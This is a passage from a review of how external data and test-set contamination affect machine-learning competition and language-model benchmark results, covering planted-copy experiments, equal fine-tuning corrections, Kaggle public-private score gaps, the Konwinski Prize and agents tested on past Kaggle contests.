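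The declarations for two other DS@GT runs are harder to explain. Both runs used a ranking program that the team had trained mostly on about 4,000 questions written by a language model, yet the team declared that one used only provided data and that the second also used other data. Even a team that publishes its methods in detail can describe the same component in two ways, so comparing the declared groups could easily mislead.

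The organisers had taken 172 of the test descriptions from a public dataset of film questions, and they warned teams not to train on it. The form also required teams to say whether they were fully confident that no data from that source had entered their system, including through a pretrained model. Only two of the eight outside teams said yes for all their runs. SRCB honestly answered no for its winning run, but that doesn't show that the run benefited from copies of the test descriptions.

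### Why paired results are still hard to interpret

Too few teams entered both tracks to estimate a typical effect of external data, and some of them entered the same system in both. These teams are also not a random sample, because a team with a large private archive has more reason to enter an open track. In ChinaVoices, the second- and third-placed transcription teams have no open-track result, so it is unclear whether TeleASR would have kept its lead if those teams had also used more data.

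A team that finds external data unhelpful can skip the open track or submit its restricted-track system there too. Comparing each team's results on the two tracks may therefore overstate how much external data usually helps, as published ablations may.

Unequal effort could have the opposite effect. If only the restricted track has official rankings, as in ChinaVoices, a team may spend most of its time on that entry. FOMO25 reduced this problem by giving each track its own $1,000 in prizes.

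Computing power can also differ between tracks, along with the data. Munk and colleagues found that Open Track teams generally used larger models and more processors. MIPLAB started from a ready-made network in one track and pretrained its own for the other, using four processors for about 40 hours. More computing wasn't necessary to win the Method Track. *From 100,000+ images to winning the first brain MRI foundation model challenges*, by the winners Gordaliza, Banus and colleagues (2026), reports about 36 hours of pretraining on one processor, against 100 to 1,000 hours for comparable systems of another design. Still, if a team increases both its data and its computing, comparing its two scores can't show how much each contributed.

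Organisers can deal with some of this by fixing more of the method. The SSL3D organisers allowed only two network designs and fine-tuned every team's pretrained model themselves. If a contest did this and also had each team pretrain its model on two different collections, the results would be much closer to a controlled experiment. But teams would have less freedom to find the best way to use the extra data, and finding it is one reason to have an open track.

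FOMO26, the successor to FOMO25, keeps both tracks and enlarges the provided collection to 306,303 scans. According to the contest plan, *FOMO26* (2026), the two tracks are meant to allow fair comparison while leaving room to explore larger scale and different ways of selecting data. Two of the four new tasks also forbid fine-tuning, so differences in fine-tuning can't affect those scores. But a team that enters both tracks can still change its network and pretraining method along with its data, as FOMO2JOMO did, so its scores may differ between tracks for reasons other than the data.

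## Controlled experiments on overlap and on related training data

Teams that enter an open track usually change several things along with their data, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of the data have to control the training themselves. They have done this mostly with language models, which they test on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed test set that anyone can download and run.

Some experiments add copies of the test to the training data to measure the effect of overlap. Others add training data for the same kind of task, but no test questions, to measure the effect of related data.

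### Translation tests planted in the training data

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) used test sentences from the 2023 WMT competition. They trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

They first had to check that the training data did not already contain the test examples. They searched the data for runs of eight tokens from each example and extended every match as far as possible. They dropped an example if its longest match covered more than 70% of the sentence or of its translation. This removed 681 WMT examples and left 9,491.

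The contaminated models branched off from the clean one partway through training, so each pair shared most of its history. The team varied three things:

- what it planted: the original sentence, its translation, or both together in the format of the test
- how many copies: 1, 10 or 100
- when: 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or spread evenly between 30% and 90%

The score was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

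A sentence paired with a good translation is also useful training material, so part of any gain could be real. The team therefore tested the models on WMT's 2024 sentences as well, which it had not planted. These are the results for English to German, with both sides planted 90% of the way through:

| Model | Copies | 2023 test (planted) | Gain | 2024 test (not planted) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
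| 1 billion | 0 | 21.71 | | 17.39 | |
| | 1 | 23.37 | 1.66 | 18.43 | 1.04 |
| | 10 | 25.60 | 3.89 | 18.64 | 1.25 |
| | 100 | 28.70 | 6.99 | 19.19 | 1.80 |
| 8 billion | 0 | 30.95 | | 24.01 | |
| | 1 | 34.34 | 3.39 | 25.13 | 1.12 |
| | 10 | 40.64 | 9.69 | 25.87 | 1.86 |
| | 100 | 47.55 | 16.60 | 26.14 | 2.13 |

With 100 copies, the larger model gained 16.60 BLEU points on the planted test and 2.13 on the clean one. In the breakdown used earlier for team A's lead, about 2 of the 16.60 points would be the data term and the other 14 or so the overlap term. This split is rough because the two tests differ and a BLEU point does not mean quite the same thing at a score of 25 as at 45.

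Planting only one side of each example had much less effect than planting both. With 100 late copies, complete pairs raised the larger model's score by an average of 14.6 points across the 13 translation directions in the paper's tables. Translations alone raised it by 1.1 points, and the original sentences alone lowered it by 0.3. Planting both sides as separate texts raised scores by more than translations alone, but by less than complete pairs.

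The timing of the copies also affected BLEU. In one German-to-English run, inserting them early raised the score to about 70, but it fell to about 40 after another 100,000 training steps. The clean model finished at 33.59. Inserting copies late caused a smaller jump but a larger final gain. Spreading them evenly through training produced the largest final gain, and this is probably the most realistic case because developers usually shuffle their data.

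The models also needed some knowledge of a language to benefit from copies of the test. For Yoruba, which the team had deliberately left out of the training data, 100 copies made no difference, and BLEU stayed below 2.

Kocyigit and colleagues ran each condition only once, with a single ordering of the data, so small differences between individual languages mean little.

### How later training wears the effect away

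Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, added multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks to models' training data. They then compared each model's accuracy on these questions with its accuracy on 10,000 similar questions left out of the training data. For the comparison to work, they had to remove near-duplicate questions, which they found in all seven benchmarks.

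Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Parameters | Not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.22 | 48.14 | 56.92 | 96.45 |
| 350 million | 44.72 | 55.69 | 69.90 | 95.50 |
| 774 million | 49.16 | 64.76 | 81.30 | 96.05 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.06 | 67.61 | 82.32 | 95.40 |

Four copies raised accuracy by about 6 points in the smallest model and by almost 16 in the largest. The team estimated that even one copy might add up to 3 points in the 774-million-parameter model, although 10,000 questions would make up only about 0.003% of its training data.

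Each model in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, an amount that earlier research found makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Developers now often train on ten or more times as much. When the team trained the smallest model on 15 times the original amount, 12 copies of a question no longer made a detectable difference.

In another run, the team put all the copies of the questions early in training and then continued with new text. After five more standard amounts of text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. The new text was essential, because when the team instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the benefit of having seen the questions stopped fading and settled above zero.

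The team also tried this on OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters whose training data is public. Inserting four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through training raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. After the team ran 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Two benchmarks still showed a gain of about 2 points, and any gain on the other two was too small to distinguish from chance.

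These results help explain why the effect was so persistent in the 8-billion-parameter translation model. It trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, and its late copies came when a tenth of training was left. The 1-billion-parameter model had eight times as much text per parameter. Kocyigit and colleagues report that overlap raised scores 2.5 times as much in the larger model, but part of that difference probably comes from the ratio of text to parameters. The difference might have been much smaller if the larger model had trained on eight times as much text.

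### Whether the gain survives rewording

A model that has only memorised the wording of a test question should do worse when the question is reworded. The two most relevant experiments from 2026 produced conflicting results on this.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that require written solutions, in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on ordinary text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set. Up to about 10 copies, scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum.

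The team then either reworded the problems and kept the numbers, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Scores fell to zero or a few hundredths of a per cent, even for models trained on 316 copies. The models had evidently memorised the text. They were far too small to solve such problems in any other way, so the experiment can't show how much training on the original problems would help a more capable model with reworded ones.

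In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) used larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and found that the gain mostly remained. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with a code label and four possible values to fill in. The correct value was arbitrary, so a model that had not seen the answer could only guess. Singh fine-tuned two versions of each model for each of two programming languages and gave each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, repeated 32 times in two formats. Singh could then compare, on every task, a version that had seen the answer with one that had not.

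Without the answers, accuracy was about 25%, as expected from guessing. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points on reworded tasks and 2.8 to 5.6 points on tasks with a restructured database or programming interface.

The two results are compatible because the tasks required different things of the model. Singh's reworded tasks depended on the same link between a label and a value as the originals, so a model that had learned the link could use it in a new sentence. In the MATH experiment, the model had to reproduce a long solution from a problem it no longer recognised. Short answers to factual questions are probably more like Singh's tasks, and long worked solutions more like the MATH problems.

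This makes contamination harder to detect. An investigator can compare a model's scores on the original and reworded questions, and treat a higher score on the originals as a sign of memorisation. *CleanScore* (2026) tested this audit by planting questions in the training data of models from two families, and detected them in only one family. One model scored higher on the reworded questions even though it had learned nearly a fifth of the leaked ones.

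Filters that search training data for exact copies can also miss reworded benchmark questions. In 2023, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on such questions, and its accuracy rose by more than 20 points, according to Bordt and colleagues. *BAITBENCH* (2026) adds that datasets derived from a benchmark can also contaminate a model without an exact match. Some developers now combine several checks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

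### Practice on the same kind of task

A model can also gain from related data that contains no test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A developer might add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data, or choose the mixture of text that gives better benchmark scores.

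*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions, trains a classifier to recognise the best-matching tenth, and keeps the top 10% of the tokens for pretraining.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Their concern is that models get different amounts of it, which distorts comparisons between them. They studied 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on two benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. They described each model's accuracy with the equation

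accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

where r is the accuracy from guessing, C is the computing used in pretraining, and c is the point below which models do no better than guess. α is how fast accuracy rises beyond that point. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal computing. It came to 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

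They then corrected for unequal practice:

1. They collected training data for each task, separate from the test. For multiple-choice questions they took about 100,000 examples from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for mathematics they combined two collections with about 600,000 examples.
2. They fine-tuned every model, old and new, on the same data, going through it three times.
3. They scored all the models on the benchmark again.
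4. They fitted the equation to the new scores.

The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models, some of which had been no better than guessing, had improved a great deal, while newer ones gained little.

This comparison of old and new models is not an experiment, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways. The researchers therefore ran a controlled check using only older models. They trained one group on the practice data for a single pass, then gave both groups the full correction.

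| Comparison | MMLU lead before correction | After | GSM8K lead before correction | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The correction removed an advantage that the researchers had created, which is good evidence that the correction works. That advantage was also similar in size to the newer models' lead, so practice could plausibly account for that lead, although the check can't prove that it did.

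Memorised test questions seem a less likely explanation. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Under this method, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points on the same questions, apparently because they had become better at multiple choice. Their lead on MMLU fell to 0.8 points when the researchers scored it by the probability of each answer.

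The corrected scores still rose with pretraining compute, and the equation fitted them even better than before, which suggests that heavy fine-tuning does not make all models look alike. After the correction, three well-known model families followed nearly the same trend, although one of them, Qwen 1.5, had previously looked clearly superior.

### Equal training and agreement between rankings

Benchmarks often rank the same models differently, even when they are supposed to measure the same skill. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether unequal preparation was part of the reason. They fine-tuned each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

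They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau between benchmarks was 0.52 before fine-tuning and 0.76 after, and tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on the order of about 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

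The benchmarks would also agree if the fine-tuned scores mostly reflected how easily a model can be fine-tuned, so agreement alone does not show that the rankings are right. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation by measuring how well the models predicted ordinary text from 2025 before fine-tuning them. The resulting ranking matched the later benchmark rankings well for base models, which have had no training in following instructions (average tau of 0.78), but less well for models that had already had such training (0.51).

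Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a practical weakness in the correction. They fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several collections of reasoning problems, and its accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. The comparison may still be fair if all models get the same data, but the scores depend heavily on which data the researcher picks, and the ranking might too.

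Their alternative needs no separate training set. They first train the model on a single question with its answer, to teach it the format. They then train it on the test questions without the answers. The model attempts each question many times and is rewarded for attempts that match its most common answer. Changing the initial question changed accuracy by less than 1 point. They also trained on half the questions and tested on the other half. The two halves gave nearly the same scores, so the models had not simply adapted to particular questions.

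They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions reportedly led by an average of 27 points, but this lead almost disappeared once every model had the same extra training. The earlier scores came from other groups' papers, so differences in testing may explain part of the change.

The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's solutions and stayed ahead. It seems to have learned more from them than the format of the test. The AIMO-2 winners' gain from such solutions may have been similarly lasting.

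### Measuring potential or the system as released

The main objection to equal training is that it scores a system nobody has released. Someone who downloads a model and uses it unchanged gets its original performance. If the developer spent months on practice data, that performance includes the benefit of the work, which the correction hides.

The objection applies especially to the comparison of reasoning models. Several of those versions were ahead because of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the correction applied reinforcement learning to the base model too. The base model then caught up, which shows how easily others can obtain the same gain, but not that the original training achieved nothing.

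Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. They call what they measure a model's "potential" and recommend scoring models as released when the aim is to see whether they are ready for use. But they reply that many people choose a model to adapt it, and the best model as released may not be the best after adaptation. They also point out that no benchmark matches a real application exactly, so a ranking that holds across many benchmarks is a better guide for someone with a new task.

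Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training models on the task a benchmark tests to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers think a ban on training models for the task would be equally hard to enforce, so it makes more sense to give every model the same preparation.

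*Leaderboard Incentives* takes a theoretical approach, modeling developers as players in a game. It proves that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer could always do better by changing only its own strategy. If all models receive equal tuning before the test, then under what the paper calls mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

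The reply is convincing for someone choosing a model to adapt, but much weaker for someone buying a finished product, who has good reason to look at the model's score as released.

Equal training is also often impractical. Many benchmarks have no training set, and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models.

Training on related problems does not reliably correct for overlap. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems, which are separate from its test problems. This reduced test error for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set, but increased it for models that had seen more, apparently because they forgot some of the memorised solutions.

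### What carries over to competitions

Experiments with planted copies are a good model for a competition whose test cases come from a public archive or an earlier edition. They are much less relevant when the organisers write new test cases and keep them hidden.

The translation results suggest that copies of test examples help much more when they include the answers. A team that trains on a test patient's scan without the outline probably gains far less than one that has both. However, none of these experiments has shown this for medical images, and an image network might gain more from unlabelled test cases than a translation model does.

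The findings on forgetting are less reassuring for competitions than for large language models. A language model may train on billions or trillions of new tokens after seeing a test question, whereas a competition team typically trains its model on the same few hundred or few thousand cases many times, right up to the deadline. This is closer to the run in which Bordt and colleagues repeated the same text and the effect persisted. Copies in a team's own training set, like those that Isensee and colleagues suspected in their brain tumour data, are therefore more worrying than a few copies in the pretraining data of the team's starting model.

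These effect sizes do not transfer to tumour segmentation. Four copies raised a 1.6-billion-parameter model's score on multiple-choice questions by almost 16 points, but this result is little help in estimating how much four copies would add to a Dice score. A system that already outlines most tumours well also has less room to improve.

The experiments on related data apply more directly to competitions. In most competitions every team trains on the provided data, and this shared training is already a rough version of the correction. It should work best when the provided data is plentiful. In FOMO25, for instance, the few labelled examples for estimating age could not offset the advantage BrainAgeNeXt had from earlier training on that task. A like-for-like comparison would have required training every team's network on the same large set of scans with known ages.

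Organisers can't always impose equal training, because in many contests a team's main contribution is how it trains its system. Equal training suits contests such as SSL3D that compare pretrained models. The organisers still have to choose the fine-tuning data and settings, and should check whether another reasonable choice would change the ranking.

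## Retests on new data and searches for overlap

Researchers can plant copies of test data or give every model the same training only if they control the training. Outsiders usually have only the finished system, its scores and perhaps part of its training data. They can look for overlap by scoring the system on data that did not exist when the team built it, or by searching the training and test data for copies.

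### What a fall on new data can show

A system cannot have trained on cases collected after the team finished it, so any gain from copies of test cases in its training data disappears on a new test. But scores also fall if the new cases are harder. To allow for this, a researcher can retest a second system that never had the suspect data and compare how far the two scores fall.

In the invented example of teams A and B, A gained 1 point from copies of test cases in its external data, while B used only the provided data. Suppose a new test is 3.5 points harder for both:

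| System | Old test | New test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with external data | 82.5 | 78.0 | 4.5 |
| B, provided data only | 81.0 | 77.5 | 3.5 |

A's score falls by 1 point more than B's, exactly the amount A had gained from the copies. This calculation assumes that the new test is equally hard for both. If A's external data happened to resemble the new cases, A's score would fall less and the overlap would look smaller than it was.

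On the new test, A still leads by half a point, because a retest removes the benefit of having copies of test examples but not the legitimate benefit of external data.

Sculley and colleagues cite a reassuring retest from image recognition, in which Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet in 2019. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the old test, even though that test had been heavily used for years. The hosts of OpenVaccine, a Kaggle contest on how quickly mRNA vaccine molecules break down, checked the solutions on much longer RNA sequences than any in the contest's data and found that they still worked.

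### Learning the answers from scores

A team can also learn about the test answers from its scores alone, without any outside data. Suppose a contest consists of yes-or-no questions, and the public leaderboard uses n of them. A competitor who knows nothing about the subject could do this:

1. Submit k sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

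With 4,000 public questions, each kept set is right on about 50.6% of them on average. The majority vote combines these small advantages, so public accuracy rises above 50% by an amount roughly proportional to √(k/n) for k submissions and n public questions. After 700 submissions it reaches about 59%. Accuracy on the questions reserved for the final ranking stays at 50%, because the scores contained no information about them.

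Organisers can slow this down by limiting the number of submissions. Rounding the scores to five decimal places hardly helps, because the trick works as long as the scores are accurate to about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points here.

Keeping the best of many versions of a real system has a milder form of the effect seen with random answers. Salian's *Math Test?* reports that the winners of the mathematics contest AIMO-2 submitted a model every evening and waited five hours for its score on 50 sample problems. Each additional correct answer raised the score by 2 percentage points, so a lucky version could easily look like an improvement.

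A private test set can also become less reliable if the organisers keep reporting scores on it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a slow leak. It credits Blum and Hardt with showing that developers can overfit to a test set they have never seen, meaning that they adapt a system to particular test cases in ways that do not help on others. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles, and they acknowledged the risk. Developers could have favoured methods that happened to suit those puzzles, even though random guessing would not work on ARC, where the answers are whole grids.

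### Public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If teams had adapted their systems to the public cases, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled.

Public scores rarely overstated private scores by much. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between the two was mostly within 2 percentage points, and the private scores were higher about as often as they were lower. The most popular of these contests received 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores still matched closely.

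Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the test set at random. The other four had very little test data. One had 90 public cases, another had 100 private cases, a third had 209 private cases, and the fourth had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, though they say a firm recommendation would need more research.

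The best submissions showed some overfitting. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, the top tenth by public score scored about 1 percentage point lower on the private leaderboard than on the public one. Small gaps between public and private scores were also more common than chance would explain, but a test with hundreds of thousands of cases can detect a gap too small to matter.

The study covers contests that ended by 2019, before teams could build on language models trained on much of the web. Its main finding concerns feedback from the leaderboard, and there is no obvious reason why that finding would no longer hold. The study does not measure the effect of external data.

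### Why matching scores do not rule out overlap

Kaggle normally splits the test cases at random into public and private parts. If a team's external data contains 10% of the test cases, it will contain roughly 10% of each part, and the copies will raise both scores by about the same amount. In the invented example, A would score about 82.5 on both parts, compared with 81.5 without the copies.

Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that competitors could download the unlabelled private cases, and so could have adapted to them without any feedback. They assume that this did not happen widely. The pet adoption fraud shows that copied answers can affect a final ranking.

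The gap between public and private scores can reveal little about leakage. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) describes one entry to a 2026 Radiological Society of North America contest on detecting abnormalities in knee MRI scans, which 6,299 teams entered. The entry's first submission scored 0.735 on the public part of the test set and 0.713 on the private part. The next three, which included programs shared by other teams, each scored 0.016 lower on the private part than on the public part. The gap was there before the entrant had received any feedback, so the private cases were probably just slightly harder. But the scores would show the same pattern if all these systems had trained on copies of cases from both parts.

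Comparing a model's scores on two parts of a test is a better check for leakage if only one part has been public. Sculley and colleagues cite FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's answers stick to a source document. Its makers publish half of the questions and keep the rest private, so a model that does much better on the published half may have trained on it. ASHRAE's energy contest had a similar split, because the organisers excluded the sites they knew to be public from the final scoring.

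### The case for new material

Sculley and colleagues consider leakage the most important problem in testing generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). These models train on so much material that nobody can be sure a published test is new to them. The researchers recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as someone puts it online or sends it to a company's model.

When each test uses new data, researchers can't check a result by running the same test again later. Sculley and colleagues accept this because they prefer a procedure that organisers can repeat with new data to a fixed test that everyone can reuse. Competitions suit this approach because hundreds of teams can work on the new data at the same time. All the authors worked at Kaggle when they wrote the paper, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but readers can judge the argument without relying on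 their authority.

One way to keep the answers out of the training data is to ask about things that nobody knows yet. In CAFA 5, a 2023 contest on protein function, 1,625 teams made predictions for proteins whose functions laboratories had not yet determined. The organisers scored the predictions months later, using newly published findings. No team could have downloaded the answers, though a laboratory with unpublished results could still have had an advantage.

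Organisers can also write new tasks. An international team of mathematicians wrote new problems for the AI Mathematical Olympiad. This protects against copies of the problems, though a new problem may still resemble an old one closely enough for a memorised solution to help.

The third way is to collect the test data after the deadline, as the Konwinski Prize did with software bugs. Teams submit finished systems, and the organisers freeze them before the test cases exist.

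Sculley and colleagues also respond to several objections. One is that researchers already publish new benchmarks almost every day, which might provide enough fresh tests. They reply that a benchmark stops being fresh once it is public, whereas a competition has a deadline, so all the teams finish before the answers can spread.

A deadline may exclude good work that takes longer. Sculley and colleagues answer that combining the top submissions of finished contests gave little or no improvement over the winner, which suggests that the teams had already got nearly everything they could from the data. This is not very convincing, because leading teams often share ideas during a contest, so combining their systems cannot show what a different idea would have achieved with another six months.

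LM Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, is another source of new questions. Sculley and colleagues regard it as a strong step, but doubt that anonymous visitors can provide the specialist knowledge and carefully designed cases that a good test needs. They also oppose judging models only by their performance in real use. They accept that companies will have to do this for highly specialised work, but argue that if everyone did, researchers would lose much of their shared knowledge of why models succeed or fail.

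New test cases are a good way to avoid overlap with the training data, but they don't equalise the data that competitors train on. The AIMO-2 winners trained on solutions written by stronger models, and a rival without those solutions could have lost despite having a better method. New material is also expensive, and the organisers have to keep producing it. *MathArena* (2025) avoids this expense by testing models on mathematics competitions that other people have just released. The testing has to be done quickly, because the problems are public once released.

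### The Konwinski Prize and the older coding test

In December 2024, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, offered $1 million for the first open-source AI to solve more than 90% of a new set of programming problems. One of his aims was to measure how AI coders perform "when they can't cheat" (Konwinski, 2024, *konwinski prize*).

The contest was a new version of SWE-bench, a test in which a model tries to fix real problems that users have reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. Automated tests check whether each fix works. The problems and their solutions are public, so a model may have trained on them.

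Konwinski reported in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (March 2025) that 616 teams had entered the K Prize's first round and that the organisers would begin collecting the test set. The submitted systems stayed frozen for three months while new problems appeared on GitHub. The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of those problems and received $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*.

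Open models that were available before the deadline have much higher scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems selected from the original. With extra computing at test time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 30.2% of them and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 solved 49.2%. It is tempting to blame memorised solutions for the difference, but several other things differed too:

- Size and computing: The prize was meant to encourage work on smaller models, as Semafor's *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems* explains. Systems had to run offline on limited hardware, which ruled out the largest models and every model available only over the internet.
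- Choice of problems: Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how 93 software developers checked that set, with three of them reviewing each problem for a clear description and fair tests. A fresh collection may well include more problems that are unclear or unusually hard.
- Different systems: The 7.5% and the higher scores come from different models, with different software around them.

Digital Watch describes the result as the score of "top AI models", which is misleading because the leading commercial models could not enter. The best entry did badly on new problems under tight limits. Estimating the effect of overlap would require also running the winning system on the older test, preferably alongside a system known not to have trained on that test.

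OpenAI, which used to report SWE-bench Verified scores, found more direct evidence of contamination in the benchmark. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some tests check for details the problem description does not mention. A model that saw the problem during training is more likely to know those details, and OpenAI found evidence that such models succeed more often. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting them.

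Epoch AI has estimated that 5–10% of the problems in the set contain errors. Some of these may be impossible to solve from the description alone, so a score close to 100% would be a reason to suspect memorisation.

### How to search for copies

A retest may show that a score was too high, but a search can identify which cases were copied. Sometimes there are too many to drop from the test. Cassidy and colleagues found 594 of the 600 test images from the 2017 ISIC skin-lesion contest in the 2019 training set. Removing them would leave six, far too few for a useful score.

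The simplest search is for identical files. A program computes a fingerprint for each file, a short code that depends on every byte, and checks whether any fingerprint appears in both datasets. This is fast and produces almost no false matches, but it misses copies of an image that were resized, as in the ISIC case, or saved in another format, because either change produces a completely different fingerprint.

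To find altered copies, the program can shrink every image to a tiny grey grid and record whether each square is brighter than the next. Two versions of the same photograph will have nearly the same pattern even if their sizes differ. The researcher sets a limit on how many squares may differ in a match.

A strict similarity threshold misses cropped or rotated copies, and a loose one matches images of different moles on similar skin. Checking 600 test images against 25,000 training images takes 15 million comparisons, so even a method that wrongly matches only one pair in a million would produce about 15 false matches. Someone has to look at the matches and remove the false ones.

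A search for copied images can miss a second photograph of the same mole or a later scan of the same patient, which may look quite different and still help a system with the test case. Names or patient numbers would reveal the connection, but organisers often remove them for privacy. For text, comparing questions by meaning finds more of the reworded or translated ones, but also picks up questions that are merely on the same subject.

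A researcher can estimate how many copies a search misses by planting known ones. Suppose they resize and crop 200 test images, add them to the training data, and the search finds 160, or 80%. If it also finds 48 copies that were already there, the data probably contained about 60 before the planting. This estimate holds only if those earlier copies were altered in similar ways, which is hard to know in advance.

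Even a complete list of copies does not show how much they helped. In the translation experiments with planted copies, test sentences planted without their translations brought almost no gain, so researchers also have to check whether the training data included the answers. A search also can't cover a pretrained model's undisclosed training data, so finding no copies in a team's own files is weak evidence that its system was never trained on test data.

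### AI agents tested on past competitions

Past Kaggle contests are a convenient test for AI agents that write machine-learning programs, because each one comes with data, a metric and thousands of human results. *MLE-bench* (2024) uses 75 of them. It compares an agent's score with the private leaderboard and awards any bronze, silver or gold medal the score would have earned. According to Jin and colleagues, the best system earned medals in 17% of the contests in late 2024 and in more than 60% in early 2026.

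*ScienceFlow* (2026) lists an agent's results on contests dating back to 2012. The agent reached medal level in about 7 minutes in a 2013 contest on recognising whale calls, and in 21 minutes in Random Acts of Pizza. The known leak in the Pizza contest makes that result harder to interpret.

These medals would not be a like-for-like comparison with people even if nothing had leaked. The human teams of 2013 did not have the pretrained models of 2026, and the test cases are often different because *MLE-bench* makes its private test set from part of each contest's original training data. Kaggle gave competitors those cases with their answers, so anyone who kept the original files has the answers to the new test.

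The winning solutions are also public, and Jin and colleagues describe several ways they can reach an agent. An agent with web access may find the winners' account of their solution. Other agents use a library of advice that their developers compiled from Kaggle, often without reporting whether they left out the test contests. An agent that remembers earlier tasks may also solve an old contest after learning from a newer one that built on it. Such concerns are one reason the *MLE-bench* leaderboard has paused new submissions.

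Jin and colleagues propose admitting only sources that the target contest could not have influenced. They would allow an earlier edition of the same contest, because entrants in the target contest could have studied it, but exclude later editions and any contest whose winners reused solutions from the target.

They applied this rule in their experiment with 12 target contests. The agent that wrote the notes could read web pages linked from the sources, but a filter with 1,985 address patterns blocked pages connected to the targets. The agent under test had no web search.

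Jin and colleagues decided against admitting only contests that ended before the target began, although this would have been simpler. The newest contest in a field was sometimes unsuitable as a target, for instance because its dataset was too large. In those cases, the rule would have forced them to choose an older target and discard every later contest, including unrelated ones.

Their rule keeps more sources than admitting only earlier contests would, but it is harder to apply. Kaggle competitors reuse ideas from previous contests and may not copy code or say where an idea came from. Solutions to a later contest could therefore draw on the target contest even if the later contest's documents show no link. Admitting only earlier contests would avoid that problem.

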